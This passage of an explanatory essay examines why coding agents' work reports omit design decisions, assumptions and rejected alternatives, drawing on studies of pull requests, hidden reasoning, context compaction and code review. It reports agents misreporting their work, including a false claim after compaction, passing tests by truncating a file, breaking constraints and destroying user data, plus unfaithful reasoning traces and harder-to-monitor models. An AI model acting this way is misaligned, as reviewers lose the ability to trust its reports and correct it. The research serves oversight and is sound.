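# Transparency of agent-written code: getting coding agents to state their assumptions and rejected alternatives

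## What a coding agent produces and what its summary leaves out

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading files, editing code and running commands until it judges a task finished. A programmer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and some minutes later the agent returns changed code and a short message about it. Along the way, the agent makes decisions that the request left open. Reviewers and later maintainers need to know what those decisions were, and the transparency of agent-written code is the degree to which they can find out. The closing message is often a poor guide to these decisions, even when every statement in it is true.

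### How the agent works

A language model takes in text and returns text. To work on a program, it needs software around it, called the harness, which gives it instructions and tools and manages its context, the text the model can see at a given moment. Willison (2026), in *Changes to How coding agents work*, treats the agent itself as a harness that extends a model with prompts hidden from the user and tools the model can call. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Copilot from GitHub (the site where many teams keep and review their code) all work this way.

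*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the simple loop that Codex runs. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to take a specific action, such as running a command or opening a file. If the model makes a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times for one request. When the model returns a message and no tool call, the loop stops and control goes back to the user.

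Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a short session in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file that handles logins. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the file and its tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its closing message is "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." Someone who reads only that message doesn't learn what the bug was or how the agent fixed it.

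An agent's context has a fixed maximum size, and a long task fills it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the context holds the conversation so far, file contents, command output and the project's standing instructions, among other things. Near the limit, the harness compacts the context by replacing older parts with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in this process. The details of an early choice could be lost in the same way, so they may no longer be in the context when the agent writes its closing message after several hours of work.

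The user wanted the code. A programmer normally looks at an agent's changes to it as a diff, a line-by-line record of what was added and removed. On a team, the diff usually arrives inside a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a separate line of work on the same project) into another. The pull request puts the diff on one page with a written description, the results of automated tests and the reviewers' comments. GitHub tells new users that when Copilot finishes a coding task, it opens a pull request and adds the person who asked for the work as a reviewer.

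### Four records of one piece of work

By this point the work has left four records, which differ a good deal in what they contain and who can read them.

The reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working a problem out, before it answers or between one tool call and the next. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists inspecting alternatives among the things this text is for. So if an agent weighed two designs against each other, the trace is the likeliest place to find the weighing. It is also the record that people are least likely to see. OpenAI does not release the raw text from the models it hosts, and returns a summary only to developers who ask for one. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar arrangement: no setting returns the raw text, a second model writes the summary, and on current Claude models the default is to send back an empty field. The full trace does travel with the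 session, but in encrypted form. Models whose weights anyone can download are an exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to deal with the raw reasoning that the company's own open models put out. Most people who work with a commercial agent, then, see a summary of the trace or nothing. (Whether even the full trace gives the reason that in fact produced a choice is a further problem, and one for checking.)

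The action log records an agent's commands, file reads and edits, along with their results. A reader can tell from it which files the agent opened before it changed anything, which tests it ran, and what they returned. The agent's reasons are harder to recover. For example, an entry may show that the agent opened a settings file, but not what it concluded from the contents.

Who can read the log depends on where the agent ran. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's own machine, which a colleague reviewing the code ordinarily can't read. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, Copilot sessions that run in GitHub's cloud are visible to anyone with access to the repository (the project's store of code and history), but sessions on a programmer's own computer are not shared by default. Each commit (a saved set of changes) from the cloud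 agent also carries a permanent link to the log. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) presents the link as a way to understand why Copilot made a change, but the log may not fully explain it. The logs include reasoning alongside the tool calls, but if the model's vendor releases only summaries of that reasoning, the log can hold only a summary. The reviewer must also find the relevant entry in a session that may run to dozens of tool calls.

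A pull request's diff shows reviewers everything that changed, and with enough time and skill they can work out from it and the surrounding code what the program will now do. It doesn't show which options the agent rejected. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a paper proposing better ways to oversee coding agents, gives the example of a web shop whose design rules require all database access to go through one dedicated layer of code. An agent that has to speed up the product catalogue adds a cache and fills it with a direct database query, which breaks the rule. The code passes its tests and the shop gets faster. In the diff, the change appears as a new import and a query call, and looks harmless. A reviewer who had the rule in mind would probably still catch the violation, but the diff contains neither the rule nor the agent's reason for breaking it.

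The last of the four records is the work report, the agent's own account of its work, such as a closing message or a pull request description. According to GitHub's guidance on responsible use, Copilot's cloud agent ends its first run with a summary of its changes and updates the description of the pull request if there is one. The work report is the shortest record and the easiest to read, and many readers will read only this one. The format allows agents to give their reasons, but they mostly report outcomes.

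### Decisions, assumptions and rejected alternatives

A design decision is a choice between ways of building something that the task did not settle. One test is whether another competent programmer could have built it differently and still met the request as worded. Any program contains many such choices, and people left them unexplained long before coding agents existed. In their 1986 software engineering paper *A Rational Design Process*, Parnas and Clements observed that programmers make a long sequence of design decisions and rarely explain why. They also traced many of these decisions to requirements documents, most of which do not say what the system should do when part of it fails and so leave the choice to the programmer.

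An assumption is something the agent took to be true without being told or checking, and that its code depends on. For example, an agent makes an assumption if it supposes that a service runs as only one process and writes code that works properly only in that case. If it had read in a settings file that the service runs four processes, that would be a finding, which the action log would confirm.

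A rejected alternative is an option the agent considered and did not take, so an option that never came up does not count, however obvious it looks afterwards. Software teams have long used decision records to write these down. A decision record is a short, dated document that gives a decision, its context, the options weighed and the consequences. *Architecture Decision Record*, a guide to the practice, advises listing all the serious alternatives the team considered, with the pros and cons of each.

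A disclosure is a structured statement of design decisions, assumptions and rejected alternatives, delivered with the code. Each of the three has its own section, so a reader can see at once when one is empty.

### An invented example: caching an exchange rate

Suppose a company's web service shows customers prices in a foreign currency. It gets the exchange rate for one currency pair from an outside provider, which it calls every time it needs the rate, 1,200 times an hour. The service runs as four worker processes, which are copies of the same program that each have their own memory and handle one request at a time. They started at different times and keep running.

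A developer asks a coding agent to cache the lookup, meaning that the service should keep the rate after fetching it and use it again. The request contains nothing about how old a rate may get. The agent edits the code, runs the tests and reports:

> Added caching. Provider calls fall from 1,200 an hour to at most 4. All 42 tests pass.

The company, the service and the report are all invented, but the report is of a familiar kind.

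In the code, each process keeps its own copy of the rate for 60 minutes. One process may have fetched its copy at 9:00 and another at 9:50. Two customers who ask for the same price at 9:55 could then reach different processes and see different rates. A customer who reloads the page could see the price change and then change back.

The agent also had to choose what the code does when the provider fails, and it chose to keep serving the last rate and try again an hour later. This can continue indefinitely. Say a process fetches a rate at 9:00 and the provider is down from 9:59 to 12:59. The calls at 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00 all fail, so customers keep getting the 9:00 rate until the next call at 13:00, when it is four hours old. If the provider went down on a Friday evening and stayed down, customers would still be getting Friday's rate on Sunday.

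The four processes could instead have shared one cache, in a small database that all of them can reach. Customers would then have seen the same rate whichever process they reached. A shared cache requires a trip over the network for every lookup and adds a component that can break, so the agent's choice is defensible, but the report doesn't mention that there was an alternative.

Every word of the report is true. The agent did add caching. Four processes that each call the provider at most once an hour make at most 4 calls an hour, and because a failed call also waits an hour for its retry, the figure holds during an outage too. The 42 tests do pass. They run in a single process, against a stand-in for the provider that always answers, so neither the mismatched rates nor the outage can come up in them. (An agent may also report tests it never ran, but that is a different fault, which a reviewer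 can catch by comparing the report with the action log.)

A reader could not have worked out the design from the numbers, because everything in the report fits two different designs. A reader who knew about the four processes might guess that "at most 4" means one call per process per hour. A single shared copy, refreshed every 15 minutes, would also make 4 calls an hour. With the shared copy, all customers would see the same rate, and it would never be more than about 15 minutes old while the provider is up.

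The other records would help a reviewer somewhat more:

| What the reviewer wants to know | Diff | Action log |
|---|---|---|
| Can two customers see different rates? | Yes, but only a reader who knows that four processes run will see it | Shows whether the agent looked up the number of processes |
| How old can a rate get in an outage? | A careful reader can work it out from the error handling | Nothing, since the agent never simulated an outage |
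| Did the agent consider a shared cache? | Nothing | A hint, if the agent searched the project for one |
| Why 60 minutes? | The number, without a reason | A hint, if the agent read the provider's terms |

The reasoning trace might settle the last two questions, or it might not touch on them, and the reviewer normally cannot open it.

The separate copies, the 60 minutes and the unlimited use of an old rate are design decisions. They rest on assumptions, for instance that an hour-old rate is good enough for a customer about to pay, and that an old rate is better than none. The shared cache is a rejected alternative only if the agent considered it, and the code would look the same if the agent had never thought of it.

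The agent's code may still be right for its purpose. A four-hour-old rate may do no harm on a page that shows rough prices to tourists, while a service that commits the company to the price it displays could lose money on every sale. Somebody at the company could probably say within a minute which case applies, but nobody reading the agent's report would have a reason to ask.

Leaving out the reasons also causes problems after the review. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), the software firm's case for keeping decision records, points out that a newcomer who does not know the reason for a past decision can only accept it blindly or change it blindly. A year later, a developer who wants fresher rates finds the 60-minute setting in the code and considers cutting it to 5 minutes, which would raise the provider calls from 4 an hour to as many as 48. The developer has no way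 to tell whether the 60 came from a limit in the provider's contract or the agent just picked a round number.

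## Why agents report outcomes rather than reasons

The agent that cached the exchange rate reported a result and a test count but gave no reasons for its choices. Reports like this have several causes, some well documented and others closer to guesses. Even the evidence on how common such reports are is weaker than the amount of research would suggest.

### How often the reasons are missing

Nobody seems to have counted how often coding agents leave out the reasons for their design decisions. Researchers have counted many other things about agents' pull requests, mostly in one dataset, AIDev, which covers five agents up to August 2025. Most of them use the subset from projects that at least 100 GitHub users have starred (bookmarked). It contains 33,596 pull requests, about two thirds of them written by Codex.

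The closest thing to a count comes from commit messages, the short notes attached to each commit. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) ran the commit messages from these pull requests through a classifier that passes a message only if it gives both what changed and why. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) retrained the classifier and applied it to 2,823 messages from 675 security-related pull requests in the same data. They checked 339 of the messages by hand and found that the classifier had labeled 93.2% of them correctly.

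| Agent | Messages with what and why, average over task types | The same, new features only | The same, security-related | Pull requests merged, average over task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |
| Cursor | 63% | 52% | 68% | 67% |
| Devin | 57% | 57% | 79% | 55% |
| Copilot | 41% | 34% | 71% | 45% |
| Codex | 32% | 19% | 31% | 83% |

The fourth column comes from Rabbi and colleagues and the rest from Rahman and colleagues. The averages give every type of task equal weight, which overstates Codex's overall pass rate because new features and bug fixes make up about two thirds of its pull requests, and only about one message in five passes on those tasks. Across all the security messages, 29.6% lacked the what, the why or both. Rabbi and colleagues cite an earlier figure of about 44% from research mostly on commits by people, so agents as a group don't do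 badly by comparison.

But the classifier counts a reason for making the change as a "why". "Cache exchange rates to cut calls to the provider" would pass, although it doesn't mention the four separate copies or the 60 minutes. The table's figures are therefore probably an upper limit on how many messages explain a design decision, and the true number could be far lower.

A study of something else gives an idea of how much lower. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, examined 496 pull requests and stand-alone commits in which the developers of four open-source coding agents had altered the instructions built into their products. Some reason appeared in 90% of them. Only 48% gave a reason for the new instructions themselves, and the other 42% explained just the feature or code change that the instructions came with. If commit messages by agents follow the same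 pattern, nearly half of the "whys" in the table would be of no use to someone asking about the design. (That is a big if, since the two studies looked at different kinds of change.)

Studies of pull request descriptions are less directly relevant. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code to 567 written by people. The median description was 355 words for the agent and 56 for the people. The paper suggested that the extra length may come from the agent documenting its reasoning, but did not check. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) measured the descriptions of all 33,596 pull requests for length, headings, lists, code blocks, emoji and fifteen polite phrases, but did not look at whether they gave reasons.

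Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, came closer to measuring content. For one of their measures, a model writes a commit message from the diff alone, and the real message is scored by its similarity to the model's. Agents scored slightly higher than people (0.72 against 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match). This measure rewards messages that repeat the diff and should penalize those that mostly discuss a rejected design, because that design doesn't appear in the diff. Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, also compares descriptions with edits. Such comparisons can catch descriptions that misstate the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found high inconsistency of this kind in 1.7% of cases. But a description can get a perfect score without giving any reasons.

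Two papers directly claim that agents report outcomes rather than reasons. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for richer commit messages, describes an agent's typical message as a summary of the diff. In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) write that reviewers of agents' pull requests cannot easily see which alternatives failed. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper measures how often this happens.

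People leave out reasons too. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026), whose data end in 2019, cites a finding that 34% of pull requests had no description. But Estes and colleagues point out that reviewers of human work get many of their answers by asking the author, who can usually remember. Whether an agent can answer depends on what is left in its context and on whether it had a reason in the first place.

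### What training and evaluation reward

The most popular explanation is that agent developers reward working code and ignore how the agent describes it. *The PR Description Your Coding Agent Cannot Write*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, makes this case well but has no data of its own. The usual checks are whether the tests pass, the change applies cleanly and the agent did the task. An agent can pass all of these with a poor description, so it writes whatever takes the least effort. The post adds that the same model could write five paragraphs of rationale if asked, which suggests that it doesn't lack the ability.

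Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *TESTJACK* that nearly all coding benchmarks count a task as solved once the agent's code passes a fixed set of tests. The agent's closing message does not affect the score. To measure how much the tests miss, they had a language model write new tests for each successful attempt from the wording of the task, keep those that the reference solution passed, and run them on the agent's code. A second model removed any test that demanded something the task had not asked for. Of 4,487 attempts that had passed on five benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4%) broke a requirement of the task.

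One example shows that code can pass a test without a good reason for how it does so. An agent's code had to produce a compressed file smaller than another one. The code truncated the finished file, which made it unreadable, but the test still passed because it compared only the files' lengths. The agent could have truthfully reported that all tests passed, but it would have had trouble justifying the truncation if it had been required to give a reason.

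It is fairly safe to infer that training rewards outcomes, as evaluation does. When OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, it said that it had trained the underlying model by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) on real coding tasks, and that the model could run tests repeatedly until they passed. But vendors publish little about what exactly they reward, so outsiders cannot rule out that some also score explanations. No published experiment seems to compare two otherwise identical agents, only one of which was rewarded for explaining itself.

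Reviewers give agents little incentive to explain their reasons. In the security data, 45.6% of the messages that stated both what changed and why belonged to merged pull requests, compared with 58.0% of the messages that lacked one or both. Codex accounts for part of the gap because its messages are terse and maintainers merged most of its work, but among the other four agents, pull requests with fuller messages weren't consistently more likely to be merged. Rahman and colleagues also found that 90.6% of the pull requests drew no review comments. Training an agent on merge decisions would therefore teach it very little about giving reasons.

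Projects' own rules also lean toward outcomes over reasons. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 1,345 of the instruction files that projects keep for agents contain a rule about pull request descriptions. Of these files, 27.2% require evidence of testing and 12.9% require the motivation for the change.

### The vendor's built-in instructions

When a user types one sentence to a coding agent, that sentence is a tiny part of what the model reads. Paixão and colleagues ran 1,886 releases of five agents, each in an empty folder with the same short prompt, and intercepted the first request that each release sent to its model. In the latest releases, the user's words made up less than 0.1% of the request, and the vendor had written nearly all the rest. A good part of the vendor's text was guidance on how to talk to the user. In each agent's median release,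 this guidance made up between 21% of the instruction text (Gemini CLI, Google's agent) and 40% (OpenCode, an open-source agent).

The study does not count how much of that guidance calls for brevity, but published prompts contain clear examples. A 2025 version of Gemini CLI's prompt instructed the model to "not provide summaries unless asked" after changing code. Codex's prompt from the same year made "be very concise" the default, and another version instructed the model to keep changes minimal and focused on the task. An agent following that last instruction has a reason not to add a decision record, since the user didn't request the extra file.

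Agents can also give their reasons in code comments, and Anthropic has revised Claude Code's rule on comments five times. Of the 493 releases that Paixão and colleagues captured, 186 included the instruction "DO NOT ADD ***ANY*** COMMENTS unless asked". More recent releases include an instruction to match the comment density of the surrounding code. That is sensible style, but in a project with few comments it leaves the agent little room to explain why it chose a value such as 60.

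The same Codex prompt that asked for concision also told the model to explain where and why it had made a change. The evidence shows only that these instructions exist. Paixão and colleagues did not test how any of them affects an agent's behaviour, and say that this would take controlled experiments. An easy one would be to delete the line about summaries, run the same tasks again and count the reasons the agent gives. Until someone does this, it is only an inference that built-in instructions contribute to missing reasons. An instruction to be brief is also a better explanation for a three-line message than for a 355-word description that mentions no rejected alternative.

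### Hidden reasoning traces

As described above, OpenAI and Anthropic give users either a summary of the reasoning trace or nothing. Google does much the same with Gemini, letting developers who use it request "thought summaries".

The companies have given different reasons for hiding their models' raw reasoning from users. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it said it wanted to monitor the raw trace for signs of bad intent. This works only if the company doesn't train the trace to look acceptable, and OpenAI did not want to show users text that it had left untrained in that way. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Anthropic showed the raw text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 but switched to summaries with Claude 4 a few months later, explaining in its documentation that this was to prevent misuse. Google introduced its summaries in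 May 2025 and described them as a clearer format that would make the models easier to understand and debug.

Vendors hide reasoning traces, but this only partly explains why agents report outcomes rather than reasons. An agent can draw on its own reasoning while that reasoning is still in its context, and nothing in these policies stops it from giving a reason in the closing message. The policies do prevent readers from checking the trace for reasons the message leaves out. If the agent weighed a shared cache against separate copies and then reported only the test count, a reviewer with the raw trace could look there for the comparison.

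### Reasons that compaction removes

An agent may lose access to its own reasons during a long task. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) describe a case of this that they found in an ordinary working session and turned into an experiment.

The agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. A simulated user had complained that text copied with the mouse from a terminal program came out with stray line breaks and spaces, and wanted an extension to fix it. The agent found that an extension could intercept the program's copy function and noted in its reasoning that it had decided to do this. Its context filled up before it had written any of the extension. After the compaction, it built a workaround instead and falsely told the user that nothing could intercept the copy.

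Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before the compaction and changed only the compaction method. They judged each run by whether the code it committed followed the original plan. All 15 runs with compaction switched off followed the plan. With their own method, which keeps the agent's visible prose word for word, 24 of 35 runs did. The figure was 12 of 35 with a method that reduces the history to a digest, and 13 of 35 with the harness's default, a summary written by the model.

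All three methods drop the agent's reasoning, so none kept the sentence in which the agent had made its decision, and the model that wrote the summaries was never given it. (The researchers' method has a tool for looking it up, but the advantage remained when they disabled that part, with 40 of 70 runs keeping to the plan.) The verbatim prose did preserve the agent's remarks as it acted on the decision, such as a line announcing that it would check how extensions connect to the screen. In many runs, these remarks seem to have been enough for the agent to recognise what it had been doing. In most runs, the agent went back to the source file that handles copying. With the prose kept verbatim, it had already restated the plan when it opened the file in 70% of those runs (54% and 48% in two cut-down versions of the method), compared with 33% after a digest and 23% after a summary. This last comparison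 was exploratory, but for the main tests the researchers registered them in advance and used scorers who did not know which method a run had used.

The summaries also misreported the agent's conclusions, which is worse than omitting them. Of the 35 that the model wrote, 26 stated flatly that an extension could not intercept the copy, although the agent had concluded that it could. Some of the agents then treated this as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no way in. If such an agent had to justify its workaround, it would give a coherent reason, apparently remembered from the evidence, that had played no part in its thinking before the compaction. In a repeat with a commercial model, GPT-6.1 Terra, all 20 summaries presented the investigation as finished without a solution, and none of those runs kept to the plan. When the prose was kept verbatim,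 14 of 20 runs kept to it.

This is one session, and the researchers were testing their own product. They also measured what the agent built, not what it reported. Still, it shows under controlled conditions that compaction can erase a decision, and the reason for a decision is unlikely to survive if the decision itself is lost. Nobody knows how often this happens in everyday work. A five-minute fix never fills the context window, so compaction can't explain the missing reasons there.

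### Choices that nobody weighed

The explanations so far apply only if the agent had a reason for its choice. For many choices, it probably never had one. A language model writes code by continuing the existing text, and it can adopt a design because it is part of a common pattern, without first doing anything like comparing alternatives. For example, it may set a cache timeout to 60 minutes because the timeout needs a value and 60 minutes is a typical one. Human programmers often work this way too.

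In the benchmark audit by Yao and colleagues, one agent seems to have made a design decision without considering the alternative. It had to make a small programming language support assigning values to an array in steps, including backwards. Its code copied the elements one at a time, straight into the original array. This works unless somebody assigns an array to its own reverse. Then the code overwrites elements it still has to read, and [1, 2, 3] becomes [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1]. Copying the values first would have avoided the problem. Whether to copy first or write in place is a real design decision that affects users, but Yao and colleagues classify the failure as an overlooked case, and it is hard to imagine the agent weighing the two options and picking the one that loses data.

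This cause remains an inference, because it is hard to prove that an agent never considered something. There is also some evidence against applying it too broadly. Woolford and Suzuki read the full reasoning of the 101 Qwen runs that abandoned the plan after compaction, and in only 3 of them had the agent never considered intercepting the copy. In the others, the agent had a reason, often a mistaken one. But whether to intercept the copy was the central question of that task, and the agent spent hundreds of steps on it, far more attention than anyone would expect it to give a timeout.

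### Whether the full trace would be enough

If vendors published the raw traces, the first difficulty would be reading them. The session in the compaction study had reached 333 entries and nearly filled a context of 176,128 tokens (pieces of words) before the agent wrote a line of the extension. The key decision took up one sentence. Around it the agent repeatedly raised and dismissed doubts, as that model habitually does, so a reader who stopped partway could draw the wrong conclusion.

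Estes and colleagues examined which of eleven things that code reviewers need to know can be found in an agent's complete record. The record can identify the agent, the model and the prompt. It only partly meets other needs, including the reason for a change and the suitability of an alternative solution. To find alternatives, they propose searching the record for edits the agent made and then undid. This would find designs the agent tried, but not those it considered and rejected without trying. They also propose giving reviewers short extracts, each with a pointer to the original step. This seems a better use of reviewers' time than the raw log, but they have not yet tested it with reviewers.

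A harder problem is that an agent's written reasoning may omit the true cause. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), which planted outdated lines in a project's instruction file, provides the best evidence from coding agents. Agents followed an outdated test command almost every time. When the line was deleted, they used the outdated path in only 1 of 80 runs, so the line had clearly misled them. Yet agents mentioned where the path had come from in only 2 of 133 runs.

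An earlier experiment on question answering found the same thing. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about a quarter of its reasoning traces and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and a planted hint is an unusual kind of reason, but the two experiments show that an influence can decide what a model does without appearing in what it writes.

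Newer models may write down even less of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. If that continues, each stronger generation will record fewer of the choices that a weaker model would have had to work out in writing.

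Traces are still useful. Woolford and Suzuki chose an open model partly because they could read its full reasoning, and without that they could not have found the sentence where the agent decided. A reason stated in a trace is worth investigating. If the trace doesn't mention an alternative, however, that proves little, because the agent may have considered it without writing anything down.

### Withheld, lost and never formed

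When a reason is missing from a work report, what a team can do about it depends on why it is missing.

A reason is withheld if the agent still has it and doesn't report it. Suppose the agent had considered a shared cache for the exchange rate, decided against adding a component that could break, and then written three lines about call counts and tests because that is how its training and instructions have it finish a job. This is the easiest case to put right. Somebody has to ask, and the agent can answer from text that is still in its context. (The answer may be unwelcome. In specification satisficing, an agent considers an option that meets a requirement and then settles on one that does not, and a vague question may leave it room to skip that part.)

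A lost reason is one the agent had but can no longer access. Suppose the agent read early on that the provider's contract discourages frequent calls, chose 60 minutes for that reason, and went through two compactions before it finished. Asking for the reason at the end is too late. The agent will probably answer anyway, by working out what might justify the number, and its answer may be as confident and as wrong as the claim that nothing could intercept the copy. To keep the reason, the agent has to write it down when it makes the choice, in a place where compaction won't remove it, such as a project file.

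If an agent sets the maximum age of a price to 60 minutes only because similar code usually has a round number there, it never formed a reason that better questions or fuller records could recover. Asking for one can even mislead the reader, because the agent may invent a justification that looks just like a real one. An honest entry would be "60 minutes: default, no alternative considered". This tells anyone who knows how old a price can safely get that the decision is still open.

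## Deciding which choices need an explanation, and for whom

If an agent wrote an entry like "60 minutes: default, no alternative considered" for every choice it made, nobody would read the list. Even the small caching change contains many choices, down to function names, and most don't matter. Whether a choice matters depends on what happens if nobody mentions it and who has to deal with the consequences.

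### What unstated choices cost

The largest body of evidence comes from conversations in which a developer noticed a problem and objected. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories. Most were chat histories that developers had saved in public projects. The other 5,785 came from an early release of the dataset described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors had agreed to public logging. Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and counted only those in which the developer pushed back in the conversation.

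The language model GPT-5.4 read each session and drafted a record of every such episode, with quotations as evidence. It then checked whether the quotations supported each record and kept 16,118 of the 29,896. Two experts read 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. Annotators rated how completely the method had captured the valid episodes in another 30 sessions, giving it an average of 1.77 out of 2. The model also labeled each episode, and its labels matched the experts' 82% of the time on average. For causes, the match was only 72%, but the two experts agreed with each other in only 65% of those cases.

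| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| It misreported the state of its own work | 22.58% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| It misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% |
| It went beyond the request | 10.20% |
| It ran a malformed command or used a tool wrongly | 2.87% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels.

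Misread intent is the category closest to an unstated design decision. In 44.10% of misread-intent episodes, about 1,900 episodes or 12% of the total, the agent filled a gap in the request with something plausible that the developer didn't want. In one, a developer asked whether a page of memes could be paginated. The agent built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user moves down the page, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. The agent had mentioned in passing that the page would be scrollable, but it hadn't presented this as a choice between two kinds of pagination.

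Broken constraints are a different problem, because there the developer had already settled the matter. An explanation doesn't excuse the agent from following the instruction, though a report of the departure would at least save the developer from having to discover it. (False reports about the work itself come up again under checking.)

In 90.50% of these episodes, the developer lost only time and some trust in the agent. In another 8.44%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes. In one, an agent that was supposed to help set up passwordless login changed the configuration of the user database, which the developer said destroyed existing users' data. In 9 of the 11, the damage extended beyond the code the agent was editing, to the state of the whole project or to outside systems. The size of a diff is therefore a poor guide to how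 hard its effects will be to undo.

All these figures are shares of visible conflicts, so they leave out cases where the developer quietly fixed the code or never noticed the choice. The developer who asked for the exchange-rate cache, for example, would probably have thanked the agent and moved on. The discarded records hint at what is missing. About 4,800 of them were labelled as cases where the agent had misread an intention or done unrequested work, but the developer had not objected. Tang and colleagues attribute these labels to the model's own standard for how an agent should behave. That is reasonable, but some of the records may involve choices that nobody noticed.

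Developers may also be checking agents' code less closely. In the newer release of their dataset, with almost 18,000 sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that users objected or interrupted in half of all turns, while agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. The agent wrote virtually all the committed code in 41% of sessions, and the share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Users kept more of the agent's code in these sessions than in those where both wrote code (65% against 56%), which Baumann and colleagues say could mean better code or less scrutiny. I doubt better code is the full explanation, because an automated scanner found that the code in these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves.

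### How much people need to understand

The team that builds Claude Code wants people to spend as little time as possible on review, provided that reverts (merged changes that someone has to undo) and incidents don't rise (Wang, Osmani and Lunt, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Claude writes about 90% of the product's code, and the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author.

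Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the diff in a fresh context. Other agents then look for bugs and vote on each finding, and a separate pass checks for security problems. A classifier rates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. Some parts of the code always need human approval. The blogger paddo (2026) lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control automated checks in *Claude Reviewing Claude*.

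From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These are good results, although there was no comparison group and the number of reverts may not have fallen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, reverts would have risen by a fifth. A bigger limitation is that people revert only the mistakes they notice. The exchange-rate cache would count as a success by this measure, because nobody would have had a reason to undo it.

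The team also claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). That is probably true of most large programs, including those written entirely by people, but it doesn't mean a team can do without anyone who understands the billing code.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that review also builds shared understanding of the code. A few months earlier, Osmani wrote in *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) that teams used to learn how a system fit together as a side effect of reading each other's diffs. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* says that engineers with a question about some code used to find the person who wrote it, and now ask Claude first. Claude can usually work out what the code does by reading it, but it can't tell why the timeout is 60 minutes unless someone recorded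 the reason.

Some developers go further than the Claude Code team. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) tells readers to stop reading code unless they work on truly critical infrastructure. Osmani himself is more moderate. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), he argues that people needn't read every line, but that every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it. GitHub also holds the developer who merges the code accountable for it.

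paddo likes the team's process but objects that every reviewer in it is Claude. In five weeks of paddo's own logs, a model from another company reviewed 51 changes or revisions that Claude had already reviewed, and in 29 of these reviews it found a serious bug that Claude then confirmed. One was a refund that the code counted twice after a payment timeout. The numbers are rough. The 29 reviews covered only about 10 changes, 12 of them concerned a single pull request, and some of the bugs arrived in commits made between the two reviews. Still, shared blind spots would be a particular problem for unstated choices. If one copy of a model picks 60 minutes because it looks normal, another copy may well pass it for the same reason.

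Critics worry most about the long-term effects on developers. *Beyond the 'Diff'* describes a loop in which developers who can't keep up with an agent's changes lose track of how the system fits together. They then notice fewer violations of its design, and those violations make the system even harder to follow. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it experimentally.

### Experiments on understanding

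Several recent experiments have tested whether people understand code less well when a model writes it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of Java alone and another with a chatbot. For a third task, participants only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in each participant's two solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

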